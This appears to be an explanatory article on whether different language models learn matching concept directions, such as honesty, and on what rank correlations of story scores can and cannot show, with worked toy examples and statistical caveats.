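# Do independently trained language models learn the same concept directions, and what can rank correlation on story scores show?

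## What is a concept direction, and what would it mean for two models to share one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It does this by computing with long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that many human concepts, such as honesty or fear, seem to correspond to particular directions in the space these numbers define. A concept direction is one such direction in one model. Several research groups have built directions for the same concepts in models from different developers and asked whether the results agree across models. The answer matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because a deception detector is more useful if what it detects also exists in other models. It also bears on a broader dispute about whether neural networks, given enough data, all come to represent the world in the same way.

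### From tokens to directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 36 in Qwen3-8B), and each layer updates it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its values at one token and one layer are the model's activations there. In Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, the list has 4,608 entries. Any list of numbers describes an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, so activations have a direction.

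The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form: every concept has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for whatever concepts are present,

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n.$$

If that is roughly right, how far an activation extends along the honesty vector should indicate how much honesty the text contains. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that most such research is based on the expectation that this measurement rises steadily with the presence of the property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features have approximate directions, from a strong form, that nearly all do. Comparing honesty across models requires only that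 honesty has an approximate direction in each model.

A model has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The usual explanation, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, is that the features' directions overlap instead of being at right angles. So a reading along the honesty direction will also pick up some of any feature whose direction overlaps with it.

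### Difference in means and the story score

To find a concept direction, researchers commonly take two piles of text, one for each pole of a contrast such as honesty and deception. They run the model on every text, average the activations within each text and then across the pile, and subtract one pile's average from the other's:

$$v = \mu_{\text{honesty}} - \mu_{\text{deception}}.$$

This method, called the difference in means, gives one vector $v$ for each model and layer. A story score measures how far a story's average activation $h$ lies along $v$. The simplest score is the dot product, $h \cdot v = h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + \dots$. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which ranges from -1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the length of the activation.

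Take an imaginary model whose residual stream holds three numbers. Its average activation is (2, 1, 3) on honest stories and (1, 2, 1) on deceptive ones, so the honesty direction is (1, -1, 2). Three new stories come in:

| Story | Average activation | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product after tripling the third number everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.73 | 20 |
| B | (1, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 16 |
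| C | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.41 | 5 |

The dot product puts story C on top. The cosine puts story A on top, because C's activation is long but points less squarely along the honesty direction. So even within one model, "how honest is this story?" has two answers, depending on a choice that looks like a technicality. (The last column comes up again below.)

### Building directions from stories

Most concepts don't come with two matched sets of text, so recent work has a language model generate them. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They released neither their code nor their stories, but Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the procedure on Gemma 2 27B and described each step.

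Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. Each story has to convey its emotion without using the word for it. Hollowell checked a sample of 300 and found that 298 clearly depicted the right emotion and none used the banned word, though he was the only coder. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers average the activations of the model being studied over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotional content should have come through. They then average over all the stories for that emotion and subtract the grand mean across all 171. To clean the vectors, they run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, find the directions along which those activations vary most, and remove from every emotion vector as many of these directions as it takes to account for half the neutral variance. All the activations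 come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, which is layer 31 of 46 in Gemma.

The resulting vectors look sensible. In Gemma, for example, the vectors for *afraid* and *scared* have a cosine similarity of 0.987. But Hollowell cautions that the vectors capture how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it in fiction, and ordinary writing about emotion may differ.

In this scheme, the fear vector is fear minus the average emotion, rather than fear minus an opposite. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake. For example, most of the other emotions on such a list are negative, so subtracting the average from *calm* mostly gives a general pleasant-versus-unpleasant axis, and the result changes whenever the list does. The stories for different emotions also come from separate requests, so a vector can pick up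 differences in topic or tone unrelated to the emotion.

They fix this by pairing each concept with a named opposite and treating the pair as the unit. A human writes only a one- or two-sentence description of each pair. For *genuine goal pursuit* against *reward hacking*, the description is of one agent that works earnestly toward the intended objective and another that finds ways to get the credit without achieving it. The generating model first writes a setup, then uses it to write two stories, one for each concept, with the same cast and the same progression of events. This should cancel out most of what is unrelated to the concept.

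Scherbakov and colleagues did this for 1,036 pairs chosen for their relevance to AI safety, ranging from *compassion* against *cruelty* to contrasts in coding style. For each pole of each pair, two models (Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-v4-flash) each wrote stories in five languages (English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, with ten setups per combination. The resulting collection, Feature Stories, has 5 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 stories per pole, or 2,072,000 in total, and cost about $500. The researchers then computed difference-in-means vectors at every layer of six other models. These were Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to act as an assistant. As in the emotion work, they skipped the first 50 tokens of each story.

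In one of their checks, a vector built from only eight stories per pole already separates unseen stories well. Its median AUROC (the chance that a random story from one pole scores above a random story from the other, where 0.5 is a coin flip) lies between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors built from separate draws of eight, in the same model, have a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The direction takes hundreds of stories to settle, and two vectors built from 500 stories per pole each have a cosine of at least 0.994. So two rather different directions can separate the same two poles about equally well, which complicates inferring a shared direction from shared scores.

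### Why the numbers themselves cannot be compared

Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare an honesty vector from Llama with one from Gemma. It is undefined if the two models' residual streams have different widths, because the vectors' entries can't be paired up. Even if the widths match, the coordinates are arbitrary, since nothing in training ties entry 17 of one model to entry 17 of the other.

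The cosine between two models' concept directions can be low even when the models behave identically. Suppose we build a second version of the toy model in which every list in the residual stream has its last number moved to the front, and adjust the weights to match. It gives the same output as the original on every text. Its honesty direction is (2, 1, -1) instead of (1, -1, 2), and the cosine between the two is -0.17. By that measure, the two models represent honesty in nearly unrelated ways. But the stories' activations are reordered in the same way as the direction, so all three stories keep their scores. Story A's activation, for example, is now (1, 2, 0), and its score is still 4.

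*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to two maps of one city drawn with north in different directions. The same landmark appears in a different place on each map, though both maps may be accurate.

Which properties of a direction survive a change of coordinates depends on the kind of change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should have to state which changes they allow before claiming that two representations are the same. Rotations and reflections preserve all geometric properties, including lengths. Uniform rescaling changes lengths but preserves cosines. An invertible linear map can stretch one axis and squash another, so it can change cosines too. A difference in means still makes sense under such a map,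 because recomputing it from the transformed activations gives the transformed version of the original vector.

A story's score can change even when the information in the activations does not. In the last column of the table, the third number of every activation is tripled. The activations still hold the same information, because a later layer could undo the change with one multiplication. But the honesty direction becomes (1, -1, 6) and the stories now score 20, 16 and 5, which moves Story C from first place to last. In principle, then, two models could represent honesty equally well and still rank stories differently, just because the relative scales of their dimensions differ. If two models do rank the stories the same way, either their relative scales must be similar or the stories must differ so much that the scales hardly matter.

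### Three comparisons that remain

We can always give two models the same input. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the standard way around the problem of coordinates, which is to feed both networks the same items and compare the resulting patterns. For concept directions, this comparison has three versions, each stricter than the last.

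The least demanding test is to compare story rankings. Each model scores the same stories with its own honesty direction, and the researcher checks whether the two orderings match, usually with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and -1 for reversed ones. The models can have different widths because the test doesn't compare coordinates. But it reduces a vector with thousands of entries to one number per story, so it misses anything about the direction that doesn't affect these stories' scores.

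A more demanding comparison looks at the relations among many concepts. Within Llama, for example, we can compute the cosine between the honesty vector and the vector for admitting error, or between honesty and compassion. Doing this for every pair of concepts gives a table, and Gemma has a table of the same kind. Correlating the two tables is called representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method neuroscientists use to compare brains. Scherbakov and colleagues do this with all 1,036 of their pairs, which gives 536,130 cosines per model, and report strong agreement between the three families. Matching half a million relations is harder than matching one ranking of stories, but the table does not include that ranking, because the cosines between concepts do not determine where any given story ranks.

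In the most demanding comparison, a researcher fits a map from one model's activations to the other's on a shared set of inputs, then tests the map on new inputs. Shang and colleagues constrain the map tightly. They reduce both models to the same number of dimensions, equalize the variance along each, and then allow only a single rotation or reflection. They test the map on the displacement between two concepts, such as *dog* minus *cat*. Each concept is the average over its members, so the displacement is a difference in means. Between pairs of language models, the displacement mapped from one model and the corresponding displacement in the other have an average cosine of 0.91.

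It matters how flexible the map between the two models is allowed to be. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kornblith and colleagues: if a model has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, a similarity measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear map can't tell representations apart. With 4,608 dimensions and a thousand stories, a flexible enough map can align nearly any two sets of representations. This makes the held-out test essential. The best version of it is causal. Researchers map the direction into the other model, add it to that model's activations (this is called steering), and see whether the output becomes more honest. If a direction from Llama makes Gemma's output more honest, it is hard to attribute the match to the choice of similarity measure.

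For all three comparisons, the researcher must also choose which layer of each model to compare, and no choice is neutral. Scherbakov and colleagues match layers by relative depth when they compare cosine tables. For some of their other measurements, they use the layer where each model's vectors classify stories best, which is layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What "convergent" can mean

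Researchers use the word "converge" to make three different claims about models. They often present evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

A high rank correlation on a set of stories establishes, by itself, only the modest claim that the models agree on those stories. Yao and colleagues note that two representations can have the same structure on one collection of inputs and differ on others, so any such result depends on the collection as much as on the models. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, similarly told Quanta Magazine that testing one dataset doesn't show what would happen on a weirder one. Alexei Efros, of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that a well-known demonstration that image models and language models grow alike used a dataset of Wikipedia pictures and captions, in which the picture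 and the text carry much the same information by design.

A larger claim is that the models share a structure, an arrangement of concepts that would reappear with other texts, other genres and other ways of building the vectors. People usually mean this by a shared concept direction. Supporting this claim requires varied tests, and the more they differ, the better.

The largest claim is that any well-trained model would arrive at the same structure. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models trained on different data, even different kinds of data, approach one representation of the world that produced the data. Even strong agreement among existing models is weak evidence for this claim. Shang and colleagues support the hypothesis in general but concede that they have not shown their shared geometry to be the only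 one compatible with good performance. Other geometries could also work, and today's models might all have this one for historical reasons.

Even a structure that arises every time may not reflect much understanding. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that language models develop a periodic pattern in their number vectors, and that the frequencies of the number tokens are enough to produce it. The pattern therefore need not reflect anything learned about arithmetic. The experiment kept a small model's design fixed and replaced each number in its training data with another drawn at random according to how common it is. This removed every clue about which numbers go with which contexts, but the pattern still appeared. A different kind of agreement, in the geometry of the number vectors, did depend on what else was in the data. Both would count as convergence in the loose sense.

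### What "independently trained" rules out

Independent training rules out copying as the source of agreement between two models, but it does not establish what the source is. If the models started from different random weights and neither was derived from the other, they did not inherit a common coordinate system, so any structure they share must have developed separately in each.

In its narrowest use, "independently trained" describes models of the same design trained on the same data, with only the random seed changed. Even these models can diverge during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), which compares the models' predictions and not their activations, found stretches of training in which the predictions grew less alike while every model got better at predicting text. Shang and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for 44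 models with different designs and training methods, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They do not require the models to have separate training data. If two models learned from largely the same web pages, a match between them could reflect quirks of those pages. Matches between models with separate data would be more convincing, and matches between text models and image models would be more convincing still.

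Separately trained models also usually share a basic design, since nearly all current language models are transformers with the same basic arrangement of layers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between models using CKA, which correlates two models' tables of similarities between inputs. Untrained models, whose weights were still random, scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612, so training made the models less similar by this measure. Shang and colleagues found the reverse with their displacement measure, which is near zero for random networks and high for trained ones. The disagreement seems to reflect differences between the measures more than a contradiction about the models, because some measures respond to architecture alone.

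Feature Stories uses two million stories and a thousand concepts, but only three of its models were trained separately. Its six models form fifteen pairs, and in three of those pairs one model is the instruction-tuned version of the other. The other twelve pairs all compare Qwen with Llama, Qwen with Gemma, or Llama with Gemma. One of the two story generators is also a Qwen model.

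## How does rank correlation compare two models' story scores, and what can it not detect?

A rank correlation of 0.8 between two models' story scores is often weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If both models only separate honest stories from deceptive ones and order the stories within each group at random, the expected correlation is already about 0.75.

### From story scores to a correlation

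The researcher uses each model's honesty direction to score the same set of test stories, preferably ones that were not used to build the directions. The researcher then ranks the stories within each model, with rank 1 for the lowest score, and correlates the two lists of ranks for every pair of models.

The subtraction must be honesty minus deception in every model, so that a high score always means "honest". Researchers should also choose the layers before looking at the correlations. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B alone have 36 × 32 = 1,152 possible layer pairs, and the best of those correlations will look better than a typical one.

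Spearman's formula needs only the difference $d_i$ between a story's ranks in the two models and the number of stories $n$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It holds when no two stories tie, which is nearly always the case with scores that have many decimal places. Here are six stories with invented scores from two imaginary models:

| Story | Pole | Score in model A | Score in model B | Rank in A | Rank in B | $d^2$ |
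|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deception | -3.1 | 41 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | deception | -2.0 | 38 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | deception | -1.2 | 52 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | honesty | 0.9 | 97 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | honesty | 1.4 | 88 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | honesty | 2.6 | 140 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 - (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 1 - 24/210, or 0.886. The two rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of neighboring stories.

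### Why use ranks, and what do they throw away?

Model A's scores run from about -3 to 3 and model B's from 38 to 140. Real models also differ in this way. Scherbakov and colleagues multiply each steering direction by the typical length of the activations at that layer, because otherwise the same steering strength would mean different things in different models. Cosines remove the length of the activations, but one concept's cosines can still have a different center and spread from another's, so the same researchers standardize each concept's cosines before comparing several concepts within one model.

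Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores. Both ignore the scores' unit and zero point, but Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and there is no reason to expect one model's scores to be a straight-line function of another's. With Spearman's, any relationship that keeps the order counts as perfect agreement. It is also less sensitive to outliers, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out. In the table above, the Pearson correlation of the raw scores is 0.95. If model B's score for story 6 were 1,400 instead of 140, the Pearson correlation would drop to 0.66, while Spearman's would stay at 0.886.

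The same example shows what rank correlation misses. If one model scores a story ten times as high as another model does, relative to the rest, the two have arguably processed that story differently, but the ranks are identical as long as both models put the stories in the same order. Rank correlation also treats two adjacent stories the same way whether their scores are almost tied or far apart.

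Rank correlation also ignores where the threshold between honest and deceptive stories lies. In model A, the rule "a score above zero means honest" classifies all six stories correctly. In model B, every story scores above zero, so the same rule would classify every deceptive story as honest. Carrying a deception detector from one model to another requires a cutoff, which even a rank correlation of 1 would not provide. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which seven language models score the same texts, partly addresses this by reporting both the Pearson and the Spearman correlation. If the Spearman correlation is much higher, the models agree on the order of the scores but not on their spacing.

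### Telling the poles apart is enough for 0.75

Suppose that half of the stories are honest and half are deceptive, and that both models rank every honest story above every deceptive one, but their orderings within each half are unrelated. The models then agree only on whether each story is honest or deceptive.

With $n$ stories, the ranks run from 1 to $n$ and have a variance of about $n^2/12$. The deceptive stories have an average rank of about $n/4$ and the honest ones about $3n/4$. The variance of these two averages is $n^2/16$. This is the only variation that the two rankings share, since the rest is random, so the expected correlation is

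$$\frac{n^2/16}{n^2/12} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

For small sets it is slightly higher, for example 0.752 with 20 stories and 0.771 with six.

The argument extends to any number of groups. Suppose that the stories come in $K$ equal groups, that both models put the groups in the same order, and that each model's order within a group is random. Each group covers a stretch of $n/K$ ranks, so the variance inside it is $n^2/(12K^2)$, which is a share $1/K^2$ of the total. The rest is common to both models, so the expected correlation is

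$$1 - \frac{1}{K^2}.$$

Three groups give a correlation of 0.89, five give 0.96 and ten give 0.99. If a researcher commissions stories at five levels of honesty to make the test finer, two models that recognize the levels but agree on nothing else would therefore have a correlation of 0.96. The groups can also be unrelated to the concept. The stories in Feature Stories come in ten genres, and if both models scored fables highest, then letters, then memos and so on, that alone would raise the correlation.

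When the poles are perfectly separated, we can also work backwards. Write $\rho_w$ for the average of the correlations within the two poles. For a large set of stories,

$$\rho \approx 0.75 + 0.25\,\rho_w, \quad\text{so}\quad \rho_w \approx 4\rho - 3.$$

| Correlation over all stories | Average correlation within poles |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | -1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |

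So two models with an overall correlation of 0.8 hardly agree on which honest stories are more honest. At an overall correlation of 0.5, which many papers would call moderate agreement, they rank the stories within each pole in exactly opposite order. In the six-story example, the overall correlation is 0.886 even though the correlation within each pole is only 0.5.

Real directions don't separate the poles perfectly, but the calculation survives. If model A separates the poles with an AUROC of $A_1$ and model B with an AUROC of $A_2$, and the models agree on nothing beyond that, the expected correlation is

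$$3\,(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Two models with an AUROC of 0.8 each would have an expected correlation of 0.27. With AUROCs of 0.9 it would be 0.48, and with perfect separation it would be 0.75. On stories like those in Feature Stories, the directions separate the two poles almost perfectly. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from one generator's stories, tested them on the other generator's, and still got median AUROCs between 0.993 and 0.998. Two models with these AUROCs and no other agreement would have an expected correlation of about 0.74, so on a test set that mixes both poles, only a correlation above roughly that value is evidence of further agreement.

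Researchers can address this by computing the correlation separately for the honest stories and the deceptive ones, and reporting both next to the overall figure. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) takes a similar approach when it uses Spearman correlations to test whether similarity measures predict how well a model trained for a task in one African language does in another. It reports a separate correlation for each of nine combinations of model and task rather than one pooled figure, because pooling across models can reverse the sign of a correlation. The table above shows a similar effect, since two models that disagree completely within each pole have a positive correlation overall.

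A low within-pole correlation is harder to interpret than a high one. The generators wrote every honest story in Feature Stories to express honesty, but they weren't asked to make some more honest than others. If the honest stories hardly differ in honesty, each model's ordering of them will reflect whatever else affects the scores. The test works better with stories written to vary in their degree of honesty. With five levels, the researcher would also compute the correlation within each level, or at least compare the overall correlation with 0.96 rather than with zero.

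A high within-pole correlation is good evidence that the models share more than a yes-or-no distinction. It doesn't show that what they share is honesty, since sentiment, length or vocabulary could also order the honest stories the same way in both models.

### Different directions can rank stories alike

Suppose a story's score depends on how truthful its characters are and how formal its prose is. These two features are unrelated across the stories, and truthfulness varies more, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for formality. Model A's direction is (1, 1), so its score is truthfulness plus formality. Model B's direction is (1, -1), so its score is truthfulness minus formality.

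These directions are at right angles, so if we could put both in the same coordinates, their cosine would be 0, as we would expect for two unrelated concepts. The scores have a covariance of 9 - 1 = 8, and each has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so their Pearson correlation is 8/10 = 0.8. If the features are normally distributed, the Spearman rank correlation is 0.79. The rank correlation is high even though the two models treat formality in opposite ways, because the stories differ very little in formality.

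Now keep both directions and change only the stories:

| Variance of truthfulness | Variance of formality | Correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | -0.8 |

Nothing about the models differs between these rows. In general, for directions $u$ and $v$ and a table $\Sigma$ of the variances and covariances of the story features, the correlation is

$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}.$$

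The features that vary most in the test set dominate this expression. A feature that doesn't vary drops out, so the two directions can differ along it by any amount. A mixed set of honest and deceptive stories is a particularly weak test of whether the directions agree, because the difference between the two kinds of story accounts for much of the variation by design.

The eight-story vectors from Scherbakov and colleagues are a real case of this inside a single model. In the same story-count experiment, the researchers also built vectors from larger samples. They scored 25 unseen stories per pole and averaged the results over eight draws. These are the ranges of the medians across three models:

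| Stories per pole | AUROC on unseen stories | Cosine between independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Within a single model, two vectors for honesty are about 64 degrees apart when each is built from eight stories per pole. Even if vectors from two models could be compared directly, an angle that large would not by itself show that the models represent honesty differently.

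Sampling error explains nearly all of the change. Suppose each vector is a true direction plus an independent error whose squared length is inversely proportional to the number of stories $N$. The expected cosine is then about $1/(1 + k/N)$ for some constant $k$. Fitting $k$ to the cosines at eight stories gives values between 9 and 12.5, which predict cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, matching the measured values. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such errors can change a vector's direction a lot without changing its story scores much, because most of the error lies in directions along which the stories hardly differ.

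More data removes errors of this kind, but not every difference between directions. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared a vector built only from Qwen's stories with one built only from DeepSeek's, the median cosine was about 0.87 in all three models. Vectors built from equally large mixed samples have cosines above 0.99, so the two generators' stories do give different directions. This difference barely affects classification. With training sets of equal size, a vector built from the other generator's stories had an AUROC within 0.002 of that of a vector built from the same generator's stories. The researchers conclude that two vectors can classify similarly without having the same direction.

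These results concern AUROC, which depends only on how the scores of stories in one pole compare with those in the other. They don't show that the vectors also put the stories within a pole in the same order, which would have to be measured separately.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a similar argument about steering in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. To a first approximation, adding a small vector to the activations changes the output by a fixed linear function of that vector. If the function sends some directions to zero, adding any multiple of them to a steering vector doesn't change the output, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

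They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they built one vector from the difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts and another from the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from -0.54 to 0.32. Automatic classifiers still rated the outputs steered with each vector about equally, with average differences below 0.27 standard deviations.

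The mathematical argument seems right as far as the linear approximation goes, but the experiment is less convincing, because two vectors that each do very little would also have about equal effects. The most striking case, a pair of sentiment vectors in Llama with a cosine of -0.54, adds to this doubt, since one would expect vectors that point in roughly opposite directions to push sentiment in opposite ways if they push it at all. Ruling out the possibility that both vectors do very little requires comparing the results of steering with each vector to the results without steering, as well as to each other.

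### Noise makes agreement look weaker

The correlation can also come out too low, because random error in two measurements reduces the correlation between them. Statisticians have known this for over a century, and Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives it. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores and with each other. The errors then leave the covariance of the two scores unchanged but increase both variances. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so it falls.

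How far it falls depends on the reliability of each score, which is the share of its variance that comes from the true score. If the reliabilities are $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations. With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.76. If both models had reliabilities of 0.8, two models with identical true scores would have an observed correlation of 0.8.

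The noise in the scores comes from the direction, which depends on the stories used to build it. A language model run twice on the same story gives the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the story's score along a given direction is essentially fixed. To estimate the reliability, a researcher can split the stories used to build the direction into two halves, build a direction from each half, score the same test stories with both, and correlate the results. If the halves correlate at $r$, a direction built from all the stories has a reliability of about $2r/(1+r)$, because it uses twice as much data. A correlation of 0.8 between halves implies a reliability of 0.89 for the whole. The estimate should come from the same kind of stories as the correlation it corrects, because reliability over a set that mixes both poles mostly reflects how well the scores separate the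 poles, and it can be much lower within one pole.

Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$ gives an estimate of the true one. Spearman (1910) defended this correction, which had met with much opposition, on the grounds that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently someone measured the two things as well as on the things themselves. His worry still applies. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked language models in several languages how wrong the acts in a set of short stories were, ranked the stories by the answers, and correlated the rankings with published human ratings. When the researchers took each answer from a sentence the model wrote freely, the average correlation was 0.63, whether the question was plain or phrased in the negative. When they read the answer from preset tokens instead, the correlation was 0.60 for the plain question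 and 0.25 for the negative one. A reader who saw only the 0.25 might decide that the models' moral rankings had little in common with people's, when much of the shortfall came from the way of reading the answer. (The paper adds that even a high correlation with the human ratings would not show that a model's judgments are correct.)

The correction can also mislead, because it assumes that the two models' errors are independent, and in most cross-model studies they aren't. Researchers usually build every model's direction from the same stories, so if the honest stories happen to mention lawyers more often than the deceptive ones, every direction may pick up a little of "lawyer". These shared errors raise the observed correlation, and correcting for unreliability would exaggerate the agreement further, sometimes past 1. For instance, an observed correlation of 0.85 with both reliabilities at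 0.8 gives a corrected correlation of 1.06, which is impossible. A better design builds model A's direction from one half of the stories and model B's from the other half, so that quirks of one half can't affect both directions, although quirks of the generator that wrote both halves still can.

Even without the correction, it helps to know how well a model agrees with itself. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares tables of similarities between emotion vectors across six settings, and also measures how well each setting agrees with itself. For each emotion, the researchers drew a new sample from its 1,200 stories, with some stories appearing more than once and others not at all, and recomputed the vectors. In every setting, 95 percent of the pairs of resampled tables agreed at 0.9976 or higher, on a scale where 1 means identical.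 Agreement between different settings ran from 0.9917 to 0.9964. These values are close to 1 but below the self-agreement level, so the sampling of stories can't explain the small differences between settings.

The same comparison also helps interpret lower correlations. If scores from two Llama honesty directions, each computed from a different half of the data, correlate at 0.7, and scores from Llama and Gemma also correlate at about 0.7, the test shows no difference between the models, but it may be too noisy to detect one.

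Rank correlation can also fall when scores bunch together. In the story-count experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues asked whether concept pairs with stable directions were also the ones that a few stories could classify well. The rank correlation across the 1,036 pairs was highest at eight stories per pole, between 0.77 and 0.82. With fewer stories, the AUROCs were noisier and the correlation was lower. With more stories, the AUROCs were less noisy, but nearly all were close to 1, so the pairs hardly differed and the correlation fell, reaching between 0.49 and 0.66 at 128 stories. Within-pole story correlations can fall for the same reason.

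### How precise is the number?

A correlation computed from a few stories is imprecise. Researchers usually calculate a 95% confidence interval using Fisher's transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(\rho)$, which stretches the scale near 1 and -1. They find the limits 1.96 standard errors above and below $z$, then transform them back to correlations. For rank correlations, a common standard error for $z$ is $\sqrt{1.06/(n-3)}$, where $n$ is the number of stories.

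With 20 stories and a correlation of 0.8, $z$ is 1.099 and the standard error is 0.250. The 95% confidence limits for $z$ are 0.609 and 1.588, which correspond to correlations of 0.54 and 0.92. Bonett and Wright's standard error, given in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, replaces the 1.06 with $1 + \rho^2/2$ and gives limits of 0.50 and 0.93. A correlation of 0.8 from 20 stories is therefore compatible with moderate to very strong agreement.

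| Number of stories | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54–0.92 |
| 100 | 0.71–0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.78–0.82 |

These formulas are approximations, and they are least reliable for small samples and strong correlations, both of which are likely in a small story test. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) tested newer confidence intervals by simulation. Coverage was generally close to the 90 percent target. It was somewhat off in smaller samples when the true correlation was 0.8 or -0.8, though Fisher's transformation helped.

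When a test mixes stories from two poles, it is more informative to compare the correlation with what pole separation alone would produce than to check whether its confidence interval excludes zero. Suppose two models perfectly separate 10 honest stories from 10 deceptive ones but agree only by chance on the order within each pole. Their correlation will average about 0.75 and can vary by chance from roughly 0.64 to 0.87, so an observed value of 0.8 is not evidence that they agree any further. Correlations within each pole don't help much either, because with only ten stories, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95 percent interval from about -0.5 to 0.75.

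Large story sets fix this, but the formulas overstate how quickly, because they treat every story as an independent draw. In Feature Stories, a single request to the generator produced all ten setups for one language and genre, so the 2,000 stories for a concept pair come from about 100 requests. Stories from the same response may resemble each other, as the two stories from one setup do by design. A safer interval comes from resampling whole requests, recomputing the correlation each time, and taking the range that covers 95 percent of the results.

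The pairs of models are even less independent than the stories. Six models give six rankings and 15 correlations, and each ranking is used in five of those correlations. If one model's direction is poor, five correlations drop together. Two high correlations can also force a third to be high. If model A correlates with model B at 0.9, and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, however C was trained. And because all the models read the same stories, an unusual set of stories can shift every correlation at once. The average of the 15 correlations is therefore much less precise than an average of 15 separate experiments would be.

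The six models in Feature Stories come from only three families, and the three comparisons between families overlap because each family appears in two of them. More stories would give a more precise estimate of how well these six models agree, but a claim about language models in general would still rest on a sample of three families.

It helps to report the spread of correlations across model pairs as well as the average. *Same Text, Different Numbers* gives the minimum, mean, median and maximum of the 21 correlations among its seven models, separately for each quality the models scored. The mean over all qualities is 0.52, but agreement varied a lot between qualities. It was highest for sentiment and innovation and lowest for integrity and a measure of how specific the text is. A study of concept directions should also report pairs within a family separately from pairs across families.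 An average of 0.85 over 15 pairs could mean that every pair is near 0.85, or that the three base-and-tuned pairs are at 0.99 and the other 12, all cross-family, average 0.815.

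## How closely do different models agree when they read the same texts?

Nobody appears to have published the exact story test, which would score the same stories with each language model's own concept direction and report a rank correlation for every pair of models. Scherbakov and colleagues correlate rankings between Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but they rank the 1,036 concept pairs, for example by how well a direction built from a few stories classifies new stories. A high correlation there means that concepts that are easy to detect in one model are easy to detect in the others, but the models could still put the same stories in different orders. The evidence on whether models order texts similarly comes from studies that differ from the story test in their texts, scores or models.

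### Two near misses

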